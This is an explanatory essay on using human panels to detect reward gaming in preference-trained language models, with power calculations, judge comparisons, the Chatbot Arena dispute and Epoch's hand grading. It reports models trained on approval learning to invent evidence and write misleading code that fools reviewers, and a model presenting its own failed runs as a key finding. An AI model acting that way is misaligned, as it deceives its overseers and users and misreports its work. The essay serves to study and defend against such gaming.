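Hiding the source matters because readers may expect a newer model to be better. The blinding can still fail if most of the late checkpoint's replies open with "Okay", since readers will recognise them after a few pairs. The developer should choose the two checkpoints in advance. If a panel picks the best of thirty checkpoints, its vote for the winner is partly luck, and a fresh panel has to confirm the result.

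### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose readers really prefer the late checkpoint 55% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to tell this from an even split is roughly

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the true preference. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the check an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, which statisticians call 80% power. With p = 0.55, the part in square brackets is (0.98 + 0.418)/0.05, or about 27.96, and its square is about 780.

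| True preference | Comparisons needed | Cost at $7.50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $36,750 |
| 55% | 780 | $5,850 |
| 60% | 194 | $1,455 |
| 70% | 47 | $353 |

The price comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, for which Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid trained writers $75 to judge the quality of ten pairs of short excerpts, and general readers about $15 an hour. If each pair took six minutes, 780 comparisons by general readers would cost about $1,170.

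A company can afford that once or twice per training run, but not continuously. Yang and colleagues had their reference judge grade a policy every 20 steps for 600 steps. Thirty such checks by trained writers would cost $175,500 and, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, would produce 1.5 false alarms on average even if nothing had changed. It makes more sense to use people only at the final checkpoint and wherever a cheaper signal, such as a split between two judges, suggests a problem.

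The 780 comparisons also have to be independent. Suppose ten readers judge each of 78 prompts, and their choices on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. Each group of ten is worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6 independent readers, so the whole panel is worth about 280 independent comparisons. That is enough to reliably detect a preference of 58% but not one of 55%. Having one reader judge each of 780 prompts takes no more reading and avoids this problem, provided no single reader judges too many of them.

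Showing that a score exaggerates progress can take far fewer comparisons. If a preference model's score rises by 2 points during training, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the late answers 88% of the time. If the true rate is 55%, about 20 comparisons will usually be enough to rule out 88%, though not to establish whether the policy improved at all. A 55% preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.2 points, so people's choices would reflect a tenth of the measured gain. Careless readers would also pull the result towards 50%, so the panel should judge a few pairs with an obvious winner as a check.

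### Experts and lay readers

Even a very large panel shows only the preferences of people similar to its members. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas compared three kinds of judge in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". They had 431 stories left after removing unsuitable ones.

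Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience served as the experts and rated all the stories without knowing who had written them. The non-experts were 96 people recruited online, and five of them rated each of 273 stories. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated the full set. The table gives average creativity ratings out of 5:

| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
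| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

A policy trained on ratings from non-experts or language models would learn to write stories that the experts disliked. Non-experts and language models gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words, while the experts' ratings depended mostly on how much a story differed in meaning from the other stories written for the same three words. The stories that models wrote were often alike. "In the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice.

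This split may be due more to how much each group read than to expertise. Each expert read 431 stories and the average non-expert read about 14, so the experts had far more chance to tire of the same magical transformations. A non-expert who had read all 431 might have agreed with them. This suggests that, to detect gaming, at least a few people should read a long run of answers from one checkpoint.

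There were also only two experts, and neither was a professional writer or editor. They correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time, so any dislike of AI writing could have affected their ratings. The non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the models' stories. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used better-qualified experts and a more demanding task. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and had them write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then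 chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged a pair that included their own work.

The table converts the study's odds ratios into the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt:

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Faithfulness to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
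| Faithfulness to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. When trained readers compared the quality of human excerpts with that of excerpts from the prompted models, they chose the human excerpt fewer than three times for each time they chose the AI one. The reported ratio of 0.13 makes this look like nearly eight to one because it divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. This squares the ordinary odds, which are about 0.36.

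The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the prompted models. The trained readers preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts even though they or their fellow students had written the competing ones, so they were not simply hostile to machines. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, so the thousands of judgments in that test cover only 30 AI texts. But readers preferred the AI excerpt on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few excerpts that happened to be good can't explain the result.

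Neither study trained a policy against a judge, so neither is evidence of gaming, but they do show that the choice of panel can determine the verdict. Experts can also cost less than general readers when their opinions are strong. Detecting the trained readers' 27% would take about 35 comparisons, or $263, while detecting the general readers' 57% would take about 400, or $600 at six minutes each.

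Whose judgment should count depends on what the score was supposed to measure. If a developer wanted to write fiction that pleases general readers, those readers' considered preference is a fair standard, and an expert's dislike of clichés doesn't prove gaming. But lay preference can't settle whether medical advice is sound. In either case, the developer should name the deciding panel before seeing any results, because afterwards they will be tempted to report whichever panel gave the more favorable verdict.

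### When people are fooled too

A policy can learn to mislead people whose judgments were not used in its training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested this using tasks with known answers so that they could count people's mistakes. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program.

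The team recruited 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer, programmers had ten, and correct verdicts earned a bonus. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer:

| Task and training score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, preference model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
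| Reading, preference model built from public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers became barely more accurate. The trained reading models invented evidence more convincingly and argued more consistently, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests people wrote for them. People spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the others, so laziness doesn't explain the change.

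Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original training code cut the passages very short. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The preference models weren't given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text, but those judges had other aids.

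Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used public votes, with a newer model, full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the score. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The original result therefore seems fragile. However, they repeated only one of the three training setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading answers. Users who tested the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had liked it.

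For subjective tasks, the flawed setup may be more realistic than the corrected one. Someone who rates advice about a family quarrel after hearing one side lacks the facts needed to check it, much like a preference model that never saw the passage. A policy can therefore gain more from making its answers plausible than from making them correct.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The public votes in that experiment came from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one. They don't know which models they are comparing, and their prompts are often new. But developers can train on past votes, as Wen and colleagues did, and a ranking based on the same kind of vote is then no longer fully held-out. Wen and colleagues also point out that such votes often come from untrained, anonymous people who spend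 about a minute on each.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by human votes. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis, and not the model Meta had released for download. The released model ranked about 30 places lower when the site tested it. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They changed their rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for others to inspect.

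Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond one entry. They reported that a few large companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result, and counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. The highest score will tend to be too high even when all the versions are equally good. If each of 27 such versions has a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

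The operators disputed some of the paper's facts and its simulations. They also said that any developer could submit models, and that one company's decision to test more versions than another didn't make the site unfair. But the best of 27 scores is still biased even if every developer can test privately. New votes after release can correct for luck, but not for a developer tuning its model to please the site's voters.

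The site had already introduced a correction for style in 2024. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(remaining gap + style effect))

The style effect depends on how the two answers differ in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold text. If model A wins 60% of its votes, the total gap is 0.41 in log-odds. If its longer, more heavily formatted answers account for 0.30 of this, the remaining gap is 0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. The correction doesn't cover flattery or any other feature nobody thought to include. It can also remove credit for extra detail that voters found useful.

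### Grading against the standard for staff

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, graded models by hand on the kind of work it does. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee gets, and one attempt per task without human help.

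In *We tried to automate Epoch*, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader who only checked that the report contained a key finding could have given credit for this.

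*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later test met the employee standard either. Two of those models top Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a leading score there didn't guarantee work that Epoch would accept.

Replacing Epoch's human graders with a more capable model would save time, but the model might still favour its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

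The difference between the index and the hand grading doesn't prove gaming, because benchmarks mostly test other skills and Epoch compared finished models, not checkpoints from one training run. The grading standard is also a single organisation's. But Epoch's approach would suit a developer who wants to know whether training has made reports or reviews more useful. Staff could grade an early and a late checkpoint on the same assignments and count how many outputs they would accept without changes.

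### Making human checks harder to fool

More time would have helped the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. They had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Longer sessions cost more, so a developer might be able to afford only 150 careful comparisons instead of 780 hurried ones. That is often a good trade, because if hurried readers all fall for the same trick, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

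Readers also need the material to check an answer against, such as the source text of a summary or the booking record behind a travel assistant's reply. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D image from GPT-5.5 that looked like finished work. Showing that it was fake required opening the project file and inspecting the geometry. For a family quarrel, the equivalent would be the sister's account. A developer could give readers that account by writing test cases with both sides and showing the chatbot only one.

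Some faults also take training to notice, so the panel may need experts. The Center for AI Safety cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. That is close enough for a first pass over many answers, unless the policy has learned to exploit the grader.

Written reasons make a vote easier to interpret and can show where a reader went wrong. Chakrabarty and colleagues required every reader to explain each choice in two or three sentences, with evidence from the text. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. If many readers give a similar reason for preferring the late checkpoint, the developer knows which claims to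 check. The reasons themselves aren't proof, because people can't always explain their choices accurately.

The most informative judgment of advice comes after someone has used it. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to the early or late checkpoint, then ask a month later whether they followed the advice and whether they would take it again. This needs many more people than a comparison of paired answers, because each person receives advice from only one checkpoint. Distinguishing 55% satisfaction from 50%, again with 80% power, takes about 1,565 people in each group. If half of them don't answer the follow-up, the developer has to start with about 6,260 people in total, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.
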